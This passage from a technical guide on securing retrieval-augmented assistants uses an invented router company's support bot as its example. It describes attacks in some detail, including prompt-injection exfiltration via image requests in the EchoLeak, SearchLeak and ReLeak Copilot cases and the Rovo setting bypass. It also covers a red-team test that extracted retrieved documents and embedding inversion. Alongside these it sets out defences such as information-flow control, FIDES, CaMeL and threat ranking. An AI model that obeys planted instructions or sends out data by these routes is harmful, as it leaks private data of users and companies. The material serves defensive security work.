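Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, release keywords instead. The model answers the question once from each of 80 documents, and the system counts the words in those answers. If the most common words are far enough ahead of the rest, the system gives them to the model as hints for a final answer. The paper measures word overlap with the correct answer using an F1 score. On 100 items from Natural Questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6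 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the method was often no better than using no documents. Even without noise, the keyword method generally scored below ordinary retrieval on these questions, so some of the loss comes from reducing documents to keywords.

These budgets each cover one answer, and the privacy losses add up across answers. At ε = 10 per answer, the simple total for 100 answers is ε = 1,000. Zhang finds that even the best general method of adding up the losses hardly lowers that total. People with many records also have less protection than the stated ε suggests. If a patient has 20 records and the guarantee protects one document at ε = 10, the general bound for the patient is ε = 200.

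Wu and colleagues avoid the growing total by giving each document its own budget. The system deducts from a document's budget whenever the document's relevance score passes a threshold, and stops using the document when the budget runs out. In their main tests, each document could serve one question. The system answered 100 questions at a total ε of 10 and usually beat a model without retrieval. This works when questions need different documents, but a support assistant gets the same questions every day, so the refund page would be unavailable after the first customer asked about refunds. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier private answers, which uses no extra budget, but any mistake in the first answer would be repeated.

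Another option is to use the privacy budget once to make a synthetic copy of the collection, then search only that copy. Zhang explains that the privacy guarantee then covers any number of questions. But later answers can't draw on anything the synthetic text omits, which could easily include a part number or refund deadline.

Tests with known attacks are more encouraging than the formal limits. Wu and colleagues reduced the AUC of the 30-question attack from about 0.6 to about 0.5 at ε = 10. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, describes another private store that cut the accuracy of membership inference from 70.2% to 53.6% while task accuracy fell by 2.6%. But these results don't show that either system would resist other attacks. The attack by Nguyen and colleagues kept an AUC of about 0.90 against one model under several defences, including added noise.

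None of these systems suits the router company, which needs exact answers from single pages. The company would do better to keep past customers' emails out of answers to other customers and have an employee write up the useful fixes on the wiki, leaving out names.

### Getting the text out by asking

An adversary may want the text itself. Arzanipour and colleagues count an answer as a leak if it contains a sensitive passage word for word, and they suggest measuring success by how closely the answer resembles a retrieved document. The adversary only needs to be able to ask questions repeatedly. Each answer can expose no more than the chunks in its prompt, so copying a store of 20,000 chunks at five per question would take at least 4,000 questions, and more if the results overlapped. A limit on questions per user can slow bulk copying, but it does little to protect a single valuable passage.

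Arzanipour and colleagues say that telling the model not to repeat its sources is only marginally effective, and a recent test of a support assistant shows how such instructions can fail. El Yadini (2026) describes the test, an authorised attack on a client's assistant before its release, in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, an article from the security firm Quarkslab. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The first 129 of more than 200 attempts failed.

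When the testers then asked for a different output format, the assistant began to return the documents it had retrieved, along with their metadata, its calls to other tools, and the results of its safety classifier. The documents included internal procedures for support staff. A small script could then collect material from the knowledge base subject by subject. A tester who had stopped after 100 attempts might have concluded that the assistant was secure.

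To protect confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a simplified replica, which uses an invented health insurer with four made-up procedures. The replica shows how the leak happens but not how often the attack would succeed against the real assistant. The replica's server passed on whatever the model wrote. El Yadini concludes that the framework used to build the assistant isn't at fault, and that filtering the output is the only reliable fix because instructions in the system prompt screen the question but not the answer.

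A check outside the model could have stopped much of this leak, since tool calls and document metadata look nothing like a reply to a customer. The server can reject answers that contain internal fields and compare each answer with the retrieved chunks to find long copied passages. The check has to cover every format the application can return, including those the chat window doesn't normally display.

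An output filter that looks for copied passages will miss a paraphrase of a confidential procedure. The router company can also keep staff procedures out of searches made for customers and, before building the prompt, remove metadata the model doesn't need.

### What embeddings reveal

Someone who has copied the vector database can learn what it contains without querying the assistant. Many applications store each chunk's text beside its embedding because the text has to go into the prompt, so the thief can read it. Other operators store the text elsewhere and assume that nobody can read the embeddings.

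An attacker who steals a text's embedding can use it to reconstruct the text. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), early research recovered the words of a text from its embedding but not their order. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which recovers whole sentences. One model guesses the text, and a second repeatedly revises the guess by comparing its embedding with the stolen one. In its strongest setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

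In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the same method on two commercial embedding models and one older open model. They used 800 texts of each kind, between 60 and 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
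| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

When the attack didn't recover a text exactly, its output was often still close to the original in wording or meaning. The high recovery rate for health-related requests, such as questions about symptoms, may be due to their repetitive phrasing. That rate doesn't measure how often the attack would recover patient records. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure how often it recovered names or numbers, which may matter most in a stolen record.

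The attack was probably easier because the texts were short. OpenAI's default chunk of 800 tokens is many times longer but gets an embedding of the same size, so exact recovery should be much harder. Even a rough reconstruction of a long chunk, though, might show that an email concerns a particular illness or contract.

The attacker in this test had the embeddings, knew which model had produced them, and could query that model with their own texts. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five high-end graphics processors. The trained attack can be used on any collection embedded with the same model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several methods and finds that each needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. One newer method, Zero2Text, needs no leaked pairs and no training, only the ability to query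 the model. Anyone can pay to query a commercial embedding model, so that requirement does little to protect the company's embeddings.

Simple ways of disguising embeddings are unreliable. One proposal multiplies them all by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling every embedding to length 1. Adding random noise works against standard inversion attacks, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a program, trained using only the noisy embeddings, that removed noise so that text could be recovered. An operator who relies on noise should test it against an attacker who knows the noise was added.

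### Encryption, access limits and storing less

An attacker can most easily steal the contents of a vector database when it is reachable from the internet without a password. This can happen when a database is set up for a trial without a login and someone later opens it to the internet so that another service can connect. The router company can check for this in minutes by trying to connect from outside its network without a password, and by looking up its IP addresses in Censys or Shodan.

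Encrypting disks and backups makes them useless to a thief without the key, but a running database decrypts its contents for anyone with access. The company could also encrypt the text of each chunk with a key that only the application holds. Someone who copied the database would then get no readable text, but could still try to invert the embeddings, because ordinary search needs them in usable form.

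Cryptographic search can hide the data even from the company that runs the search service. *P²RAG* (2026) uses secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. It protects both the owner's documents and the user's question from servers that follow the agreed procedure but try to learn what they can. Most earlier systems slowed down as they returned more results, and P²RAG reduces this slowdown by not sorting the candidates. It may suit a hospital that must use an outside search service it doesn't fully trust. A company that runs its own database gains less, because it already has the text.

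Most operators should start with access limits because they take little work and protect both text and embeddings. The database should accept connections only from the application and the ingestion program, each with its own login. Ordinary users should never receive embeddings or exact similarity scores. These limits don't help if an attacker takes over the application, since it has to be able to search the database.

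Storing less also protects data from an intruder who gets past every login. The router company could remove card numbers and home addresses from emails before embedding them, and leave out old emails that are no longer useful. The assistant then couldn't answer questions that depend on the missing details. When the company deletes text, it would also need to delete the embedding, because someone may be able to recover part of the text from it.

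## When retrieved text is obeyed and the system can act

An outsider who can't open the assistant or reach its database may still be able to steal private data by planting text that gets the assistant to send it. The theft takes four steps:

1. A user makes an ordinary request, and the search returns the planted text among the results.
2. The model treats the text as an instruction.
3. The model can reach private data or a useful tool.
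4. The application sends the data to a place the attacker can read, or carries out an action the attacker wanted.

Suppose a stranger emails the router company's support address. A week later, an account manager asks the assistant to summarise recent complaints, and the search returns the stranger's email, which contains an instruction to send a reseller's discount to an outside address. The permission filter doesn't prevent this, because the account manager is allowed to read the contract and the assistant is searching on the account manager's behalf.

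As with poisoning, the chance that one request causes harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, given retrieval) × P(harm possible, given obedience)

If the search returns the planted email for one question in 50, and the model obeys it in 2% of those cases, up to 0.04% of questions lead to a leak. At 5,000 questions a day, that is up to two leaks a day. A model that obeys half as often would reduce this to at most one. If the assistant cannot send anything to outsiders, the email causes no leaks, however often the model obeys it.

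### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can control, and a way to communicate externally. One tool can supply all three, as in Willison's example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector could read issues posted by strangers, access private code, and submit changes that revealed that code.

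A program can leak data by loading an image or opening a web page, because the address it sends to the server can contain that data. A link that a user clicks can leak data the same way. An operator who looks only for tools that send email will therefore miss most of the ways data can leave the system.

Meta published a similar guideline, the Rule of Two, in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with outsiders. If a task needs all three, Meta recommends supervision, such as having a person approve the agent's actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes made inside the company.

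Suppose the router company later lets its assistant delete support tickets and edit the wiki. The table shows how the two rules treat five possible accidents and attacks.

| What happens | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes the assistant send out contract terms | Warns of it | Warns of it |
| A planted email makes it delete customers' tickets | Silent, because no data leaves | Warns of it, if the ticket system counts as sensitive |
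| A planted forum thread makes it edit a public wiki page | Silent | Permits the design, which has only two of the properties |
| A planted thread leads it to give a customer false refund terms | Silent | Silent |
| The model misreads a request and emails the wrong customer | Silent | Silent |

The wiki edit could do lasting damage because the assistant would later retrieve the altered page as the company's own text. Saved memory is another gap in the Rule of Two. An assistant might save a note from an outside email in one session and read it in a later session that has access to contracts and email. Unless the company still treats the note as untrusted input, each session seems to have only two of the properties.

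Both rules are quick to apply and identify the most dangerous designs, but a design that passes them may still be unsafe. Microsoft's broader rule of thumb is that anything an agent can do at a user's request can also happen through a model's mistake or a prompt injection. Under that rule, the router company would list every action its assistant can take and consider what would happen if the assistant took it at the wrong moment.

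### Three sets of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot has all three parts of the trifecta. It searches an employee's email, files and chats, reads mail from strangers, and can contact outside servers in several ways. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published three sets of flaws in it.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a vulnerability in Copilot that a research team at Aim Security found. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, from any address. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click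 attack because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything.

Four controls failed. A classifier that screens incoming text for injections didn't flag the email, which read like a request to the employee. A filter that removes external links from answers missed some of them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker's server. Copilot normally cites its sources, but it followed the email's instruction to leave the email out of the citations. As far as the team knew, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack.

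Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside an organisation causes the model to use data from inside it. It is another example of the confused deputy problem.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the second case, which the security firm Varonis found. The attacker sent the victim a link to Microsoft's own site that contained a request to Copilot. One click ran the request as if the victim had typed it. Copilot removed dangerous content from its answer only after it had finished writing. By then, the browser had displayed part of the answer and loaded an image. The list of approved domains failed again, this time because it included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which fetched the attacker's address from its own servers.

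SearchLeak's instruction therefore came through the user's own input rather than retrieved text, as with the links companies use to plant preferences in an assistant's memory. Labelling emails and web pages as outside text would not have stopped the attack.

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks found by the EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks. All three began with an email that the user did not need to open, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). One attack sent data out through a Bing image request, another through a document that Copilot created, and the third through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in an isolated environment.

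The document route worked without anyone opening the document. In tests that Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. Antipov also notes that Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves such isolated environments, but the researchers got data out of one.

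| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Entry point | Email from outside | Link to a Microsoft site | Email from outside |
| What the user had to do | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Click the link | Ask Copilot an ordinary question |
| Way out | Image request | Image request | Image request, generated document or running code |
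| Main controls that failed | Injection classifier, link filter, approved domains | Clean-up of the answer, approved domains | Injection filter, isolation of the code interpreter |
| Fixed | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |
| Known abuse | None, according to Microsoft | None, according to Microsoft | None known to Cato |

Microsoft made all the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install but had to wait for them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first report to January 2025, four months before the full fix. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft closed the last of them at least 12 weeks later.

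Image requests carried the data out in all three cases, even though Microsoft had repaired the earlier flaws. Willison observed in 2025 that vendors usually respond to such attacks by closing the route the data took. This stops the published attack, but the model remains just as likely to follow planted instructions, and any new feature may open another route. In ReLeak, two of the three routes used Copilot's ability to create documents and run code.

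Severity scores are a poor way to compare the cases. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" but scored it only 6.5 in its advisory (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). The code interpreter flaw's score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a revision. An operator can learn more by checking which data the assistant could reach and whether the victim had to do anything.

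The lack of known abuse is encouraging, but these attacks can leave few traces. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that succeeded every time its finders tested it. The outgoing request came from the service's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have no record of it. Microsoft can see more of what its servers do than a customer can, so its statements about EchoLeak and SearchLeak carry some weight.

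To reconstruct an attack, an investigator has to connect the outside email, the employee's request and the outgoing request, as Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) recommends. The router company can do this only if it logs which documents each answer used and which addresses its servers contacted.

### A setting that left the way out open

An administrator may think a setting has closed a route when it has closed only part of it. Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for working with Jira tickets and Confluence documents, has an organisation-wide setting that turns off web search. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes an attack that worked with web search turned off.

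The setting removed the search but not the tool for opening search results. A planted instruction could still get Rovo to open a web address containing text from tickets and documents, and the attacker could read that text in the web server's logs. In the demonstration, the instruction was in a file from the internet that the user had uploaded, but it could also have been in a support ticket. Rovo opened the address without asking for approval. When the user reopened the conversation, it showed the suggested ticket changes and no sign of the theft.

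PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and published its account more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. It also found that Rovo displayed images in its answers, which could provide a second way to send data out. An administrator could have discovered that the setting was incomplete by asking Rovo to open a harmless page on a server the organisation controlled, then checking that server's log.

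### Defences that make obedience less likely

The easiest defence is to mark outside text. Reddy and Gujral recommend placing emails from external senders between tags and telling the model never to follow commands found there. This may make the model follow such commands less often, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore them. In tests by Ye and colleagues, a text's style often mattered more than its label.

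Detectors are meant to remove planted instructions before the model reads them. Ravia explains that this is hard with email because a request to collect some files may be normal when sent to a colleague, and becomes an attack only when an assistant with access to those files reads it. Developers also lack good collections of real attacks for training detectors. Willison distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

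Tests with a fixed set of attacks overstate how well detectors work, because real attackers adapt. The ReLeak researchers adapted their attacks using AI agents, which, according to Antipov, wrote test cases, analyzed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts.

Model developers can also train models to ignore planted instructions, and attacks on recent models such as Claude Opus 5 rarely succeed. This training might be enough protection for an assistant that reads public web pages and can only display plain text. The router company's assistant can reach contracts and send email, so it also needs controls that work even when the model obeys a planted instruction.

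Asking the user to confirm each action can provide such a control if the user reads the request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who get too many requests stop reading them, and that attackers can trick people into approving. The application should therefore ask rarely, and ordinary code should display the real recipient and the full text, because a description written by the model could be wrong or could repeat what the attacker wanted the user to believe.

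Confirmation also covers only the steps the designer thought of as actions. Rovo opened a web page and Copilot displayed an image, and neither step looked dangerous enough to need approval.

### Restricting what can leave

Ordinary code can block a route regardless of what the model writes. The router company could program its chat window not to load images from other websites and to display links only to the company's own pages. If the assistant needs to open web pages, the company could limit it to addresses that the user typed. If the code is correct, these rules guarantee that the routes they cover stay blocked.

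The Copilot cases show where such code can go wrong. Taler recommends treating every approved domain as a possible way for data to leak if it offers a service that fetches addresses supplied by others. The application must also clean an answer before displaying any of it. This conflicts with the common practice of showing text as the model writes it, but the company could show plain text immediately and hold back links and images until the check is complete.

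Email is harder to restrict. The company might allow the assistant to reply only to the address a question came from, which would stop planted text from adding another recipient. But if the attacker asked the question, the reply still goes to them. The assistant should therefore write each reply using only documents that the recipient may read, as Bhatt and colleagues propose for messages to other people.

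Even if all these routes were blocked, an attacker could do damage without leaking data. For example, a planted email could get the assistant to promise a refund in the company's name. To prevent that, the company needs to control how outside text affects the assistant's actions.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before any important action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label. An integrity label marks text as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it or, more simply, whether it is public or secret.

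The labels follow the data. When the model reads several texts, its context gets the strictest combination of their labels. It becomes untrusted if any text in it is untrusted. If the sets of permitted readers are R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₙ, the people who may read something based on all the texts are

R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

The company can use the same rule for summaries. Before each tool call, code outside the model checks the labels against a policy. For the email tool, one policy might require every recipient to belong to R, and another might require the context to be trusted.

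Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to answer the latest email from Ridgeway, another invented reseller. The email includes a question about when an order will arrive and a planted instruction to reveal the discount in Northgate's contract. The table shows how the request moves through a system that applies only the policy on readers.

| Step | Integrity of the context | Who may read everything in it | Decision |
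|---|---|---|---|
| The account manager makes the request | Trusted | Anyone | No check needed |
| The assistant reads Ridgeway's email | Untrusted | Ridgeway and the staff who handle its account | Allowed |
| The model obeys the email and opens Northgate's contract | Untrusted | Account managers with access to both | Allowed, because the account manager may read it |
| The model tries to email the discount to Ridgeway | Untrusted | Account managers with access to both | Blocked, because Ridgeway isn't among the readers |

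The attack fails even though the model obeyed the planted instruction. To block the attack, the code only has to check where the text came from and who would receive it, so it doesn't need to detect the instruction.

If the model ignores the instruction, the assistant can answer Ridgeway normally, because nothing in its context is secret from Ridgeway. But this policy would also let a planted instruction make the assistant promise Ridgeway a refund. The company could prevent that by requiring a trusted context for every email. The assistant could not then answer any outside email without approval, because reading the email would make its context untrusted.

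### Keeping outside text away from the planner

The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, avoids some of this loss by splitting the work between two models. One plans the work and calls tools but never reads outside text, while the other, the quarantined model, reads outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, both built on this pattern in 2025.

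FIDES stores outside text under a variable name and gives the planning model the name instead of the text. The support assistant could answer Ridgeway as follows:

1. The application stores Ridgeway's email as a variable. The planner knows that the email exists but can't read it.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the email is about delivery, refunds, a fault, an invoice or something else. The application accepts only one of those five answers.
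3. The quarantined model answers "delivery". The company's policy allows this answer to guide the planner because it has so few possible values.
4. The planner looks up Ridgeway's open orders using the customer number in the company's own records.
5. It puts the delivery dates into a standard reply. The code checks that Ridgeway may read them and sends the reply to the address on file.

The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model. At worst, that model chooses the wrong category and Ridgeway gets a standard reply about refunds. The instruction can't add a recipient or open a contract, because the planner never reads it.

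A question that needs a longer answer is harder to handle. If Ridgeway describes an unusual fault, one of five categories is too little information for a reply. The quarantined model could write a summary, but the planted text may have influenced it, so the summary would also be untrusted. The company could show the summary to a support agent, who would write or approve the reply.

Costa and colleagues explain which tasks cause trouble by formally distinguishing data-independent tasks from data-dependent ones. A task is data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data turns out to be. Forwarding today's newest email to a colleague is data independent because the planner can pass on a variable holding the email without reading it. Completing the tasks on someone's to-do list is data dependent because the planner has to know what the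 tasks are. For data-dependent tasks, the designer has to let some information reach the planner.

CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program before any outside text arrives. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. An email can supply values to the program but can't add steps. This design suits requests whose steps can be predicted before the outside text is read, but not a request such as "do what this email asks".

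### What the benchmarks measured

Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling email and making bank payments while reading text that contains planted instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself.

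With the policy checks turned off to isolate the effect of its extra machinery, FIDES was 6.3% less useful than a basic agent. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. A basic planner reads all the outside text, so its context quickly becomes untrusted and the policy checks block many later actions. FIDES can keep its context trusted for longer.

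*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL, reports that it completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. A seven-point loss seems small for an agent that handles contracts. It could be larger for the router company's support assistant, because much of that assistant's work is reading what strangers wrote and deciding what to do about it.

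These results hold up better against adaptive attackers than a detector's score does, because the checks don't depend on how an attacker words an instruction. But if a company's policy is too loose, the checks will consistently allow actions they should block.

### Gaps in the guarantees

Tracking can miss information that travels without any copied text. Suppose a program sends Ridgeway a standard message only if Northgate has a discount above 10%. It contains nothing from the contract, but Ridgeway could learn something about the discount from whether the message arrives. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets that influence actions in this way. They also give an example in which CaMeL fails to mark data after a program skips one of its branches.

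FIDES can also let through values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because they can have only limited influence. Its evaluation didn't use this exception, as Garby and colleagues note, so the benchmark results don't show how safe the exception is. The five categories in the Ridgeway example depend on the same reasoning. They are low-risk because each leads to a harmless standard reply. If one of them triggered a refund, a single wrong choice could cost the company money.

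The released software has practical limits too. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers have to label each data source themselves, and the software treats unlabelled data as trusted and public. If the router company forgot to label its forum connector, the software would treat planted posts as trusted. If it forgot to label the contracts, the email tool could send them to anyone. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and secret would be safer, but a forgotten label would then block legitimate work.

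Labels are also only as accurate as the company's records. If the company labels the whole wiki as trusted, the tracking system will apply that label to any forum text that employees have pasted into the wiki.

When a policy blocks an action, the Agent Framework can ask the user for approval. Microsoft admits that these requests are still coarse. An account manager told that an email needs approval because the context is untrusted may not know what to look for, and will see the same warning for every honest customer. The request could include the sentence that caused concern and the documents used to write the reply, or unusual cases could go to a smaller group of trained staff.

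The framework checks labels before tool calls, so it doesn't check an answer that is only displayed. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in the answer. Even if every tool had a correct policy, the router company would therefore have to stop its chat window from loading outside images. It would also still need its defences against poisoning, because a false refund rule on a trusted wiki page has the right labels and breaks no policy.

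## Carrying out a security review

A security review determines which of these controls an application needs and checks that they work. Ward and Harguess analyse a generic RAG system. They define its scope, break it into components and data flows, identify risks using published catalogues, and rank them by inherent risk, the risk before anyone adds controls. The router company also has to choose controls, test them, and find someone to accept the remaining risk.

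| Stage | Questions that decide the result | Evidence that answers them |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the data flow | Where does outside text enter, and where can text leave? | A day's log of every address the servers contacted |
| Fill in the source register | Who can change each source, and who checks the change? | Permission settings and a sample of recent edits |
| List adversaries | What can each kind of account write, ask and see? | A test account of each kind |
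| Rank threats | How bad is the harm, can the company undo it, and how many people could cause it? | Published attacks, past incidents and usage figures |
| Choose controls | Does the control still work if the model obeys the attacker? | The code or configuration that enforces it |
| Test | Does the control work in the running system? | Logged prompts and tests with two accounts |
| Record the remaining risk | Who has accepted it, and until when? | A dated entry with a named owner |

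Reviewers need this evidence because people tend to describe the system they meant to build. An administrator who had turned off web search in Atlassian's Rovo could have told a reviewer, in good faith, that the assistant couldn't contact outside servers.

### Drawing the system and listing its sources

The drawing should follow a document from its author to an answer, and a question from the user to everything the application does in response. It should include outside companies that receive text, such as the one that computes the embeddings, and places that keep copies, such as caches and logs. The router company's drawing should mark the two trust boundaries that outside text crosses on its way into the prompt, and the one that the model's output crosses when it reaches the email tool or a customer's browser.

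The reviewer then compares the drawing with the network log. If the servers contacted an address that isn't on the drawing, the drawing is incomplete. The log won't show images that a customer's browser loads, so the reviewer should also open some answers in a browser and watch which addresses the browser contacts.

The source register has a row for each source. Here is a first version for the support assistant:

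| Source | Owner and end of approval | Who can write | Review of edits | Refresh | Sensitivity | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public help forum | Community manager, June 2027 | Anyone who registers | Moderators, after posting | Nightly, posts at least a day old | Public | Advice on faults, naming the forum as the source |
| Product wiki | Head of support, December 2027 | All staff | Second employee, for refund and safety pages only | Hourly | Public, except staff-only pages | Any subject, but refund and safety advice from approved pages only |
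| Customer emails | Head of support, June 2027 | Anyone with the support address | None | On arrival | Personal data | Replies to the same customer |
| Contracts folder | Head of legal, December 2027 | Legal and sales staff, using some clauses from the other side | A lawyer, before signing | Nightly, with a permission check for each question | Confidential | Questions from people on the folder's ACL |

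"None" is an acceptable entry under "review of edits" because the company can plan for the lack of review. A blank is worse because it means nobody has checked whether edits are reviewed.

To test the register, the reviewer can compare it with the list of connector accounts. A connector without a row in the register is reading a source that nobody approved. For the wiki, the reviewer could check whether a second employee approved each of the last 20 changes to refund pages. If any lack that approval, the wiki doesn't enforce the rule, and a stolen staff password would be enough to change the refund terms.

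Ordinary code should enforce the permitted uses. This is easy for contracts, where the code can check an ACL. It's harder for refund advice, because the application has to recognise that a question is about refunds. If a customer asks whether a router "can go back", the application might not recognise this as a refund question and might answer it from the forum.

### Listing who can write, ask and see

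Customers can write forum posts and emails, ask the assistant questions, and see its answers, so they can plant text and check whether it changes an answer. Support agents can also edit the wiki and read customers' emails. A supplier that stores the company's logs may see every prompt, even if it can't write or ask anything.

The reviewer should sign in as each kind of user and test what that user can do, because people accumulate access rights. A contractor might have a wiki account from an old project, and a former employee might still have a forum account with moderator rights.

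### Ranking the threats

Many organisations score each threat's likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, but this gives a rare disaster (1 × 5) the same score as a daily nuisance (5 × 1). For a system of this size, it's simpler to rank threats by how bad the harm is and whether the company could undo it, and to settle close cases by how many people could cause the harm.

Published evidence helps show which threats are realistic. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), each technique now has a maturity label. "Feasible" means that it worked in research, "demonstrated" that it worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker used it in a real incident. The labels describe the strength of the evidence, not how likely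 an attack on a particular company is.

Usage figures help reviewers estimate the harm. If customers ask 100 questions a day about refunds and a planted forum thread changes 45% of the answers, the assistant gives 45 wrong answers a day. If nobody noticed for a month, the total would reach 1,350, but a nightly test could limit it to about 45.

| | Contract terms leak to an outsider | Customers get false refund advice | A former account manager keeps access |
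|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Who could cause it | Anyone who emails support | Anyone who registers on the forum | A few employees who changed jobs |
| Evidence | Researchers stole data from a real product this way (EchoLeak, ReLeak) | Planted texts changed answers in experiments (PoisonedRAG) | The nightly copy of the ACL can be 17 hours out of date |
| Harm | Nobody can make the terms secret again | 45 wrong answers a day, which the company can correct | Someone who has already read many contracts may read a few more |
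| Main control | No email, outside images or outside links once a contract is in the prompt | Refund advice from approved wiki pages only | Permission check just before text enters the prompt |
| Test | Marker contract and an email to a test address | Nightly refund questions with known answers | Marker contract and two accounts |
| Remaining risk | An account manager pastes the terms into an email | The application doesn't recognise a refund question | Contract text survives in saved notes |
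| Owner of the remaining risk | Head of sales | Head of support | Head of legal |

The leak ranks first even though false refund advice would probably affect more people. The company could write to the customers who got wrong advice and honour a few mistaken promises, but it couldn't undo the leak once Northgate's competitors knew about the discount.

### Checking the ranking against the OWASP list

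A published list can reveal threats that a company has overlooked. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) released its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* in August, with contributions from hundreds of security experts (OWASP, 2026). The ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Invicti (2026), and the examples apply the listed threats to the support assistant.

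| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example at the router company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | The model obeys an instruction in a customer's email |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A customer learns another customer's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can delete tickets when it only needs to read them |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An update to the parser contains malicious code |
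| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with texts used to train the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One question sets off hundreds of model calls |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a refund deadline |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | An answer reveals the retrieved chunks and the assistant's tools |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search returns a contract to the wrong person |
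| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The chat window loads an image from an outside address |

The company's three ranked threats don't include unbounded consumption. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by the security firm ReversingLabs, warns that limiting the number of chat requests is no longer enough, because a single request can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations. The router company should also limit how many steps each request can take and how much it can cost.

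The list is less useful for deciding what to repair first. Improper output handling is last, but image requests carried data out in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. A company that followed the list in order would block outside images last, although that is one of the cheapest repairs. The ninth category is also more important for the support assistant than its rank suggests, because OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* also covers harmful content placed in RAG systems.

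#### How OWASP ranked the risks

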